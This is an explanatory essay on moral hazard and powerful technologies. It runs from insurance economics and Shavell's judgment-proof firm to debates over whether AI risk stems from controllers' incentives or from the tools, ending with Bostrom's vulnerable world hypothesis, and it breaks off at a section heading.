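# Moral hazard and powerful technologies: whether the danger lies in the tools or in the incentives of those who control them

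## What moral hazard is and how it arises with dangerous technology

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk, or less care, because someone else bears part of the loss. Insurers coined the term for customers who became careless or committed fraud because they were insured. Economists later gave it a more exact meaning, and it is now used in debates about banks, nuclear power and artificial intelligence (AI). With a powerful technology, the worry is about its controllers, the people and organisations that decide whether and how to build, release or use it. They often gain from moving fast, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a disaster. Many writers conclude that technological danger depends mainly on these incentives, and on the courts, regulators and other institutions that might correct them. Others reply that some technologies would be dangerous no matter who controlled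 them.

### From fire insurance to hidden action

British insurers faced moral hazard early. *Moral Hazard and the Assessment of Insurance Risk in Eighteenth- and Early-Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Pearson, 2011) describes a trade that had relied on personal trust and now had to deal with new kinds of commercial relations. The term came from nineteenth-century insurers. *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard* (Baker, 1996) traces the concept to the fire insurance trade, where it meant a mixture of bad character and temptation. Insurers also called some people "moral hazards" and refused to cover them.

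Kenneth Arrow introduced the phrase to health economics in a 1963 article on medical care. He had worked in the insurance industry in his youth, according to Grignon, Hurley and colleagues in *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*, and he used the industry's term for the fact that insured people consume more care for a given illness than uninsured people do. Mark Pauly objected to the term's moral tone. In *The Economics of Moral Hazard* (1968), he observed that a fully insured patient demands care as though it were free. Other policyholders share the cost of each patient's extra visits, so nobody has much reason to hold back, and everyone's premium rises. Pauly called this "a result not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior", in a passage quoted by the health-economics institute Penn LDI. Arrow answered that conduct can be rational, profitable and immoral at once, and gave Judas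 Iscariot as his example. Most economists have nonetheless sided with Pauly. When they say that a technology company faces moral hazard, they are predicting that ordinary people with the same payoffs would take too little care, and they aren't accusing anyone of wickedness.

Arrow and Pauly both wrote about spending after the event, which economists call ex post moral hazard. Dangerous technology mostly creates the ex ante kind, in which people take less care before any accident and so make one more likely.

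Holmstrom's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) describes the problem in a general form that applies well beyond insurance. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who chooses an action, such as how hard to work. The outcome depends on both that action and chance. The principal sees the outcome but not the action, so no contract can reward or punish the action directly. (Arrow later called this "hidden action".) In one of Holmstrom's examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. If the owner could observe the effort, the best contract would pay a flat wage on condition that the repairman worked at level 1 on Holmstrom's scale. If the owner can observe only the running time, the best contract ties pay to it. This exposes the repairman to risk he would rather avoid, and his effort still falls to one half, so the machine runs half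 as long on average.

Holmstrom also proved that any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off. This is the basic theoretical case for inspectors and auditors, though an inspection has to cost less than it saves.

### Near relations

Moral hazard in the strict sense requires a contract. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, define it by the decisions one party makes after signing that affect the other party and that the contract does not specify. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in the decision, and it requires no contract. Their example is a firm that pollutes a river upstream of a city that draws its water from it, where the firm and the people who drink the water generally have no contract with each other.

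Moral hazard arises after a contract is signed, whereas adverse selection arises from information that one party already had. It is adverse selection when a company rushes to insure a reactor because it knows the reactor is badly built. If the company insures a sound reactor and then skimps on training its operators, that is moral hazard.

Recklessness and malice are harder to distinguish from moral hazard by conduct alone. One useful test is to suppose that the controller had to bear the whole loss. A person under moral hazard would then take more care. A reckless person, who disregards risks even to his own life and money, would change little. So would a founder who sincerely but wrongly believes that the risk is negligible, because he would still expect to pay almost nothing. A malicious person wants the harm and may be willing to pay for it. The distinction matters in law. In *Suing Labs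 for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an AXRP podcast interview, the law professor Gabriel Weil explains that US law currently requires malice or recklessness before a court can award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss. A company that carefully weighed its own costs but left out those that other people would bear may not meet that threshold.

In common usage, moral hazard does not require a contract. Parra and Winter themselves call the contract requirement "tenuous", because if we follow Hobbes and treat law and social norms as one great contract, we can describe every externality as a gap in it. Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, uses the term both ways in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Trout applies it to people who take less care once an insurer has assumed their risk, and also to firms too poor to pay for the harm they may cause, although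 such firms have no policy with anyone. The broad usage is reasonable as long as people check whether remedies for the narrow kind of moral hazard also work for the broad kind. A deductible, for instance, restores some care only where there is an insurance policy.

Baker objects to extending the idea further, into politics, where some argue that if welfare is insurance against poverty, less welfare will mean fewer poor people. He thinks this is largely false, and argues that conventional accounts exaggerate how strongly real insurance affects behaviour. The same caution applies to technology. Showing that someone else would bear a loss establishes that an incentive exists, but its strength is an empirical question.

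### How controllers escape a loss

A loss can pass controllers by because it falls on outsiders, because it exceeds what they own, or because a rescuer pays.

The plainest case is harm to an outsider, as when a company such as OpenAI, in Weil's example, sells a product to a customer who injures someone else by using it. Neither the company nor the customer suffers the injury, so the price does not reflect it. Liability law can make the company pay for the harm, and Weil thinks it suits concentrated harms such as a car hitting a pedestrian. It works poorly for exhaust fumes, because each victim's share of the damage is too small to be worth a lawsuit.

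Even a victim who sues and wins can collect only what the defendant has and what its insurer will pay. Weil puts the upper limit of current insurance policies at around $10bn. US agencies value a life at roughly $10m in their cost-benefit analyses, so this would cover about a thousand deaths. An accident that killed a million people would bankrupt the company and leave most of the damages unpaid.

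Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail, or to leave the victims of a major disaster without relief. If the state compensates the victims but lets the company fail, the owners still lose everything they invested. If the state saves the company, the owners lose less, so they have less reason to prevent the accident. Charging for the rescue in advance encourages care only if the charge depends on how careful the company is. In the US scheme for nuclear power, as Trout describes it, the government set each plant's indemnity fee by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed number, so running a plant more safely did not lower the fee.

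### The judgment-proof firm

Economists have most fully analyzed the case in which a party could cause more harm than its assets can cover. Such a party is called judgment-proof, and the threat of damages deters it too little because it could not pay them in full. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100m whose nuclear plant, if built, could cause billions in losses. If an accident caused more than $100m in harm, the utility would lose $100m however great the harm was.

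Let x be spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the loss if the accident happens. Society does best by minimising the cost of care plus the expected loss:

x + p(x)L

Now take a firm with assets W under strict liability, which is a duty to pay for harm caused, however careful one was. It can lose no more than it has, so it minimises

x + p(x)min(L, W)

Society should keep spending on care until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. The firm stops when the last dollar reduces its own expected payment by one dollar. If its assets, W, are smaller than the loss, L, it reaches that point sooner, because each further dollar of care reduces risk by less than the one before. Shavell proves that the firm's care rises with its assets, and that below some level of assets it takes no care at all.

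Suppose a precaution costs $100m and cuts the chance of a $10bn accident from 2% to 0.5%. The expected loss to society falls by 1.5% of $10bn, or $150m, so the precaution is worth buying. A firm worth $4bn can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves it only 1.5% of $4bn, or $60m, and the firm declines it.

| Who bears the cost | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it, including the $100m | Cheaper choice |
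|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $200m | $150m | Buy |
| Firm worth $4bn | $80m | $120m | Decline |
| Firm worth $8bn | $160m | $140m | Buy |

The firm buys the precaution only if 1.5% of its assets exceeds $100m, which means assets above about $6.7bn. (Shavell notes that if the firm pays for care out of its own funds, slightly less is left for a court to take; the threshold then drops to about $6.6bn.) The cost of the accident, L, does not enter the firm's calculation. If the accident would cost $10 trillion instead of $10bn, society ought to pay up to $150bn for the same reduction in risk, but the $4bn firm would still pay no more than $60m. If its owners expect the state to save half their stake, they have only $2bn to lose and would pay at most $30m.

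Limited assets distort a firm's decision to enter a business as well as the care it takes once there. Say the project would bring in $120m before any of these costs. Society should refuse it, because it costs $150m even with the precaution. The $4bn firm goes ahead without the precaution, because it would itself bear only $80m in costs.

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less than due care, so a firm that buys the precaution avoids liability. It therefore compares the $100m cost with 2% of its assets, and buys the precaution if those assets exceed $5bn. Shavell finds more generally that negligence gives firms a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does when their assets can't cover the harm they might cause. But under negligence a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may take on too much dangerous business.

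A real firm could behave better or worse than this one for several reasons. The model leaves out customers who desert a company after an accident, and it assumes that the firm knows p(x) and that courts find the right defendant. Owners who dislike risk would take more care than the table implies. But W is only what a court can reach, which may be much less than what the owners have if they put the dangerous work in a thinly funded subsidiary. Compulsory insurance and minimum asset requirements can narrow the gap, though they have drawbacks of their own. Shavell (2005) compares the two remedies in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

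### Firms and the people who run them

In Shavell's model, the firm decides as one person would, but a real firm has its own principals and agents. Shareholders delegate to directors, directors to executives, and executives to the engineers who know where the weak points are. A decision that is good for the firm may therefore be bad for the person making it.

The owners of the $8bn firm gain $20m in expectation from the precaution, but the executive in charge may lose by it. Suppose she will receive a $5m bonus if the product ships this year, the precaution would delay it until next year, and an accident would cost her a job worth $20m to her. The precaution saves her an expected $300,000 (1.5% of $20m) but costs her the $5m bonus, so she ships without the precaution. Her employers could prevent this by watching her closely or changing the bonus, but they would first have to know about the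 precaution, which is again the problem Holmstrom described.

A salaried manager with no share in the profits may also be more cautious than the owners would like, because shareholders can spread their money over many companies while she usually has one career to lose. Whether she is more or less cautious than the owners, a fine on the company affects her only through what they then do to her pay or position. Shavell mentions that criminal penalties, above all imprisonment, can still deter people whose assets are too small for damages to deter them.

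### The controller who would die too

Moral hazard can persist even when a disaster would kill the controller along with everyone else, although the controller then has a personal reason to prevent it. According to Grignon and colleagues, health economists often treat carelessness about one's own health as a minor issue for a somewhat similar reason. No policy covers pain or the risk of dying, so insured people still have strong reason to stay well.

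But a patient bears most of the harm of his own illness, whereas someone who controls a technology that could kill everyone bears only one eight-billionth of the harm. Weil grants, in his conversation with AXRP, that anyone who destroyed the world would die too, but he argues that people give their own death less weight than they should give to the deaths of eight billion others and the loss of all future civilisation.

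The controller's own stake in preventing extinction is far smaller than humanity's. If he values his survival at roughly $1bn, a hundred times the agencies' figure of $10m a life, then a precaution that lowers the chance of universal death by one in a hundred thousand is worth $10,000 to him. At the agencies' figure, it is worth $800bn to humanity as a whole, not counting future generations. The second figure is not very reliable, because the agencies' method was never designed for extinction, but no plausible correction would close the gap. If the precaution lowered the chance of death by one in ten, it would be worth $100m to him and he might well pay for it. Fear for one's own life is therefore some protection against large, obvious risks, but hardly any against small ones.

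Moral hazard explains risk-taking by the losses that fall on others, so it can't fully explain why someone who sincerely believes a technology has a one in ten chance of killing him would keep developing it. He may value the reward very highly, or he may expect a rival to build the technology anyway, in which case stopping would not save him.

Parra and Winter remark in a footnote that love solves the moral hazard problem in an ideal marriage, since each partner counts the other's burdens as his or her own. A controller of a dangerous technology who felt that way about strangers would need no further incentive to be careful. One who does not is still under moral hazard in the broad sense, even if an accident would kill him too, because he would take more care if other people's deaths mattered to him as much as his own. He could not be held liable after such an accident because no court would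 be operating, and Trout notes that governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks. Any measure meant to change his incentives therefore has to work before the accident.

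## The argument that incentives, not tools, drive the risk

If controllers take too little care because other people would bear the loss, perhaps the danger of a technology lies in their incentives more than in the technology itself. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The same technology does very different amounts of harm under different institutions.
2. Controllers gain from deploying a technology early and bear little of the loss if it goes wrong.
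3. They act accordingly.
4. Checks can change what controllers stand to gain and lose, and so change what they do.

The conclusion is that the risk from a technology depends largely on incentives and checks.

Without the premise about checks, the argument would identify the source of the risk but offer no remedy. Someone who accepts the other premises but believes that nothing can restrain controllers has a good reason to stop the technology itself, which is the opposite of what most people who make the argument want. The argument also needs the word "largely", because its four premises can't show that tools don't matter. All four could be true of a technology that is far more dangerous than the alternatives.

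### Three versions of the claim

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) object to sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the system or the system that behaved in unintended ways. They want analysts to also consider what they call structure, the environment and incentives under which people make decisions. In many situations, they argue, changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. Similarly, after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off.

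Their main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Uber's engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Any engineers who replaced them would have faced the same pressure.

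The word "structural" need not mean that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, though Rohin Shah remarks in an online discussion titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that it sounds that way. Uber's engineers made a bad decision, and the pressure on them made it likely that someone would make one.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that technology can also shape incentives. On one prominent account of the First World War, which historians still dispute, the European railways helped to cause it because their interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as intended. AI might have a similar effect if it helped one state to find another's hidden missiles, because the second state would then have a reason to escalate first in a crisis. In both examples the tool creates the dangerous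 incentive, so their view does not treat incentives and tools as competing explanations.

Another version of the argument concerns competition among those who control the technology. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a scenario in which several companies are building similar systems and the first to finish gets the largest reward. When one company spends less on safety to go faster, its rivals expect to finish lower, so they cut their safety spending too. They all end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with riskier products than if they had all stayed careful. At the extreme, even the winner barely gains from winning.

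This differs from ordinary moral hazard, where a company that profits by shifting losses onto strangers doesn't want to be stopped. Companies caught in a race might all prefer a rule that bound everyone. Askell and colleagues therefore look for conditions under which companies could cooperate, meaning only that each keeps up an acceptable level of safety spending while still competing over everything else. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another, would gain a lot by all being careful, would lose little by being careful alone, would gain little by cheating, and would suffer badly if everyone cheated.

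The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest claim. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they compare it to electricity and the internet. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later that year, restates their thesis that a long chain of causes runs from a new AI capability to its effects on society, and that benefits and risks arrive when somebody deploys a system, not when a laboratory develops it. Companies, regulators and users can intervene at many points along the chain, so Narayanan and Kapoor worry less than many others about how fast capabilities grow.

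Kapoor and Narayanan also say where this view would stop applying. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), they and three forecasters who expect much faster change agree that things "would not be normal at all" if companies developed and deployed "strong AGI" within a decade. By this they mean AI that could do virtually everything people do, just as well but faster and cheaper. The guide acknowledges that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems come to improve their own design. The argument from incentives is about people who decide how to use a tool, so it applies less well if the tool starts making the decisions.

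### Objections to the premises

Self-driving cars provide some evidence that harm varies with institutions. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and had the best safety outcomes, Cruise was more aggressive and did worse, and Uber's unit had a notoriously lax safety culture. Thalidomide is a clearer comparison, since the same drug injured thousands of babies in West Germany while an American regulator kept it off the market.

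The car companies were not all using the same tool, however. Waymo may have had better software, and IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* blames faulty software for several crashes, including one in June 2022, when a Cruise robotaxi stopped suddenly during a left turn, and one in March 2023, when another hit the back of a bus. One reply is that bad software often results from too little testing, and companies decide how much to test. The article also predicts that self-driving companies will cut corners without enough regulation and clear industry standards. This reply is fair for defects that more care would have removed, but it does not apply to a technology that would do enormous harm even in careful hands, a possibility that the philosopher Nick Bostrom raises in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

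A critic might also doubt that comparisons between older technologies apply to AI. The essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion doesn't follow, because AI's effects could arrive gradually at first and still be unlike those of earlier inventions. Their guide relies less on gradual change than on the many points at which people can intervene, but this still assumes that those people will have time and a reason to act.

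The claim that controllers gain from speed and escape the losses is the easiest to challenge with examples. By the time Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, Cruise was about to close and Uber had sold its self-driving unit. They think poor safety contributed to both outcomes, and that Cruise fell behind Waymo largely because it lost its licence. The gains from speed are also uncertain. A company that enters a market late can copy the leader's research, learn from its customers and wait for clearer regulations. Askell and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that these advantages often outweigh those of going first, and say their own analysis covers "more pessimistic scenarios" in which being first is worth at least a moderate amount.

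Social media shows when controllers do escape the losses they cause. After a car crash, people can usually tell whether the product failed, and if it did, the company's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms cause. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that market forces were therefore too weak to make social media companies careful, while competition from TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more heavily on such algorithms. Askell and colleagues expect some harms from AI to be similarly diffuse, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, and they point out that future generations can't penalise a company at all. A firm also can't pay damages beyond its assets, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. The premise is therefore easier to defend if it is narrowed to say that controllers escape losses that are hard to trace,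 arrive late or exceed their assets, though they often do pay for moderate harm that everyone can see.

Whether controllers act on these incentives depends partly on their motives. Many people in companies care what their products do to others. Askell and colleagues find it implausible that companies pursue only profit, but they assume it in order to study a worst case, since they expect other motives mostly to favour care. They also warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling if companies come to believe it of themselves. A better reply to the objection is that good motives don't remove competitive pressure. Uber's engineers could have cared about pedestrians and still switched off the brake. The draft paper *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) points to a long-standing literature in which externalities and competition together lead to greater risk-taking. It adds that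 researchers have not adequately studied when the effect is severe and when it is mild. We would need to know that before treating the premise as a general law.

Mistaken beliefs cause more trouble for the premise than kindness does. Askell and colleagues observe that the safety of neural networks is hard to measure, so an overconfident company may spend too little on precautions even if it wants to be safe. Such a company would change little even if it had to pay for all the harm it caused. A partial answer is that people also have incentives to learn. A company that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to look for evidence that one is coming, whereas one that would not has less reason to look and may prefer not to know. Still, no penalty can remove the errors that remain after an honest search.

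The remaining premise is that checks work. Quillette's *The Innovation Trap* (2026) accepts most of the argument, including that the central risk of AI lies in human incentives, but rejects this premise. It argues that regulation fails because people reward invention and punish restraint, and that no regulatory regime has ever completely contained a powerful technology. The Soviet Union copied the atomic bomb within four years, and nine states now have nuclear weapons. But a check can be useful even if it doesn't contain a technology completely. *The Innovation Trap* acknowledges that treaties can slow the spread of a technology, and nine states in eighty years is a slow spread for a weapon that many governments had reason to want.

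Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, but they have generally not kept cutting safety to get ahead of each other. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces already make these companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. They mention other possibilities, including that pursuing a big technical lead may not be the best strategy, so the comparison supports the premise but doesn't prove it.

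The premise is weaker between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that no world authority can impose a rule on rival states, although governments did agree on the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about accidents, because a country that lets its companies be careless will suffer most of the accidents itself. They observe that states raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, where poor safety mostly harms the country that builds them. Their reasoning applies only to accidents that stay within borders. A government deciding how much risk to take with an accident that could spread worldwide faces moral hazard in the broad sense, just as a company does.

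### Whether tools have to be neutral

People who blame incentives often add that technology is neutral and that everything depends on how people use it. Joseph Pitt defends this view in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014). He defines a value as a person's or group's endorsement of some state of affairs, strong enough to motivate action. He argues that objects can't contain values because they can't endorse anything. On his view, inspecting a highway overpass will reveal bricks and paving but not the designer's politics.

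Pitt was referring to an overpass in a story that Langdon Winner retold in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). The story comes from Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses, the official who built many of New York's roads and parks. Moses supposedly made the bridges over the Long Island parkways too low for buses, which kept poor and Black New Yorkers, who depended on buses, away from his beach. Bernward Joerges corrected the story in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999). The law already banned buses from the parkways, planners elsewhere had also built low parkway bridges, and other roads led to the beach.

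Winner had better examples, which Joerges's correction does not affect. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that was too expensive for most small farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, though Winner did not claim that anyone had plotted this. He also argued that some technologies require a particular form of authority. A society with atomic bombs needs a strict chain of command over them, whatever it believes about democracy.

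In *On Technical Mediation* (1994), Bruno Latour argues that a person holding a gun is a new actor, different from both the person without it and the gun in a drawer. He therefore rejects both the slogan that guns kill people and the slogan that people do. Someone who only wanted to hurt an enemy may end up killing him because the gun was there. This challenges accounts that treat people's aims as fixed and tools as mere means to them. But how often people have a gun at hand in such situations still depends on who may buy guns and where they may carry them.

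Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes offer a more exact account in *Can Technology Embody Values?* (2014). They propose that an artefact embodies a value if people designed it for that value and its design can bring the value about when people use it properly. A sea dike embodies safety in this sense, even if poor maintenance later causes it to fail. Pitt can accept much of this as a description of what designers wanted and what dikes do, so part of the disagreement is about the word "value".

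Boaz Miller argues in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021) that the dispute is about more than words. Artefacts last, so the values that people build into them can go on shaping behaviour long after the builders are gone. The parkway bridges illustrate this even on Joerges's account, in which a ban kept the buses out. A legislature could have repealed the ban quickly, but the bridges would still have been too low for buses.

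The argument from incentives can work even if all these philosophers are right. Suppose that one design causes twice as much harm as another in anyone's hands, and that careless controllers cause three times as much harm as careful ones with either design. The designs are not neutral, since one makes harm easier, but institutions that turn careless controllers into careful ones would still cut the harm by two-thirds, whichever design people used. The argument depends on harm varying with institutions when the tool stays the same, which can happen even if the tool favours some uses over others. It would fail for a tool that did the same harm under every institution people could realistically create.

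Incentives also help to determine which tools exist, so bad incentives can do harm through a tool's design. Uber's car was more dangerous with its brake disabled, and the engineers disabled it because of concerns about their careers and competitors. Correcting the incentives is only a partial remedy because, given Miller's point about durability, it does not correct what people built under the old ones. A company that publishes an AI model for anyone to download can't retrieve the copies after a court or regulator gives it better reasons to be careful.

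### Dividing the blame between causes

If tools and incentives multiply each other's effects, there may be no single answer to how much of the risk comes from each. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), an article about genes and environment. If two men each lay bricks to build a wall, counting the bricks shows how much each contributed. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks, because neither man could have built any of the wall without the other.

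For example, suppose a tool's danger is 2, its controllers' carelessness is 3, and the risk is the product of the two, 6. Better engineering can reduce the danger to 1, and better checks can reduce the carelessness to 1. Doing both reduces the risk from 6 to 1.

| Order of the changes | Risk at each stage | Removed by the safer tool | Removed by greater care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer tool, then greater care | 6, 3, 1 | 3 | 2 |
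| Greater care, then safer tool | 6, 2, 1 | 1 | 4 |

An engineer who makes the tool safer before anyone improves the checks can claim 3 of the 5 units of risk removed, but only 1 if she makes the same change afterwards. Both calculations are correct. If the causes had added up, with a risk of 2 + 3, making the tool safer would have removed 1 unit in either order, and the shares would have been clear.

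The Shapley value in game theory averages the two orders, which would assign 2 units to the tool and 3 to carelessness. This may be a fair way to split a bill, but it is a poor guide to action, because making the tool safer removes either 3 units or 1, never 2.

It is more useful to ask which feasible change would lower the risk most. Carelessness is the larger number in the example, but suppose lobbying and weak enforcement meant that new checks could only lower it from 3 to 2.5. The risk would then be 5. If engineers could instead lower the tool's danger from 2 to 1.2, the risk would be 3.6, so it would be better to start with the tool. The answer can change later, since each improvement changes how much the next one would reduce the risk. If the tool's danger were 2,000 instead of 2, the risk would still be 2,000 even if the controllers were perfectly careful.

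The example also leaves out a third kind of change, making potential victims harder to hurt, which Narayanan and Kapoor stress in their original essay. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email usually has no information about whether the purpose is marketing or fraud, so restrictions on the model would block honest users or miss dishonest ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more from email filters and secure browsers, which change neither the model nor the incentives of the company that sells it.

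Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 dispute with the journalist Derek Thompson is about which changes are feasible. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson asks whether AI is normal, and they report his answer as no, at least for its dangers. He is sympathetic to extraordinary rules that would stop companies from selling systems that are too dangerous. Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, concedes that slow adoption offers no protection against criminals, who need not wait for a large organisation to change how it works. Instead of such rules, it recommends resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms spread across the early internet, people patched software and paid researchers to report flaws rather than restricting access to computers.

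Kapoor and Narayanan are two of the best-known critics of technological determinism, yet in their reply they rely heavily on facts about the tools to choose between policies. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons was at least partly enforceable, they write, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they estimate that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best private ones. Restrictions on a new model would therefore gain a few months, which they accept could be useful if schools, hospitals and power grid operators used the time to strengthen their defences.

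They acknowledge the main weakness of their proposal. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they describe the US federal government as bad at all this. A restriction on a handful of companies is cruder, but the executive branch can impose it alone. They would still rather repair the ordinary process of government. If that takes longer than the technology takes to spread, the cruder measure could lower the risk more.

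## Technologies that stay dangerous in careful hands

Better institutions can reduce a technology's danger only to the extent that careful handling can. Some technologies might be so destructive, or so easy to use, that one careless or malicious person anywhere could cause a catastrophe. Bostrom makes the best-known version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, not careful policy, and points out that people can't uninvent a technology.

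His main illustration is the atomic bomb, which is hard to build because it needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Suppose instead that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. A government could have closed the physics departments, but some of the students would have guessed the reason. It could have confiscated glass and batteries and used informers and police raids to enforce the ban, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed. The story changes only the physics, so its people are no worse than those in real history.

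The hypothesis itself is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

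- States can't watch people closely enough to stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving coordination problems between states, especially where their security is at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many people act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

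Bostrom doesn't claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true, only that nobody should be confident it is false. One weakness of the urn metaphor is that it leaves out how inventions affect one another. A vaccine makes a virus less dangerous, so the order in which people draw the balls matters as well as their colour. Bostrom allows for this by saying that a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable, but nothing in the metaphor indicates whether protection will usually come in time.

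The hypothesis leaves room for the argument from incentives, because its definition includes institutions. A black ball is a technology that would ruin a world governed roughly as ours is. Someone who blames incentives and weak checks could accept this and conclude that the world needs much stronger checks. The main disagreement is over whether people could build those checks and what they would have to give up to do so. Bostrom thinks a general ability to cope with inventions like the easy bomb would require real-time surveillance of everyone, in some cases before the invention arrives. Courts and voters would find it very hard to restrain a state with that power, so it would have a moral hazard problem of its own.

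### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types. A useful way to compare them is to ask, as with moral hazard in general, whether the people responsible would act differently if they bore the whole loss.

The easy bomb is Bostrom's example of a Type 1 vulnerability, in which a technology makes mass destruction too easy for individuals or small groups. If one person in ten million were willing to use such a bomb, that would be about 800 people today. A more damaging attack can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to carry out. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions, Bostrom expects civilisation would probably end within a few years.

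Threats of punishment would deter few such people, but their suppliers are easier to influence. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine. These companies want customers but don't want to cause a catastrophe, so licensing or liability can change how carefully they check who is ordering. This approach depends on the weapon needing a scarce ingredient or skill. If a weapon needed only glass, metal and batteries, there would be no specific supplier to regulate.

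In a Type 2a vulnerability, powerful actors have the ability and the incentive to devastate civilisation. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack, and missile submarines later did much to keep it that way, so neither side could expect to escape retaliation. Suppose that submarines had been easy to track and missile launches very hard to detect. A first strike would have destroyed the other side, and the attacker would have come through fairly well, or believed it would. Each government would then have had reason to attack out of fear that its rival was about to, so even ordinary leaders with no desire for destruction could have started a war.

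Type 2b involves many people who each do slight damage. In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, so temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. This is a textbook externality on a very large scale, because each driver or power station operator gains a little by continuing to emit and none of them causes the disaster alone.

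A Type 0 vulnerability is a hidden risk that makes disaster the default outcome when somebody discovers a technology. In Bostrom's hypothetical "surprising strangelets" example, a physics experiment sets off a process that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form and destroys the planet. Bostrom counts a case as Type 0 only if the people involved would have gone ahead even if they had been properly coordinated, because they honestly but wrongly expected the benefits to outweigh the harms. He contrasts this with a hypothetical in which the Manhattan Project calculated a 1% chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to settle the question. Its leaders might have tested the bomb anyway, for fear that Hitler would get one first. Bostrom classifies this case as Type 2a because the race with Germany would have caused the end of the world, even though it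 was an accident.

| Type | Example | Who causes the harm | Would they stop if they bore the whole loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | Researchers who misjudge a risk | Only if a harder look revealed the danger |
| 1 | Easy nuclear weapons | A few people who want destruction | Mostly not |
| 2a | Safe first strike | States afraid of being attacked first | Probably |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Very many people, each gaining a little | Yes |

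The answer for a safe first strike is "probably" because a government that counted its enemy's dead as its own would gain nothing by striking first. So two of the four types are problems of incentives, although the technology creates the incentive in both. Changing the technology can therefore change the incentive. When the Soviet Union deployed missiles on road-mobile launchers in 1985, it made a first strike against itself less attractive without altering anyone's motives. Types 0 and 1 are the real challenge to the argument from incentives, because they could persist even if every company and government paid for all the harm it did.

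### Well-meaning people who decide alone

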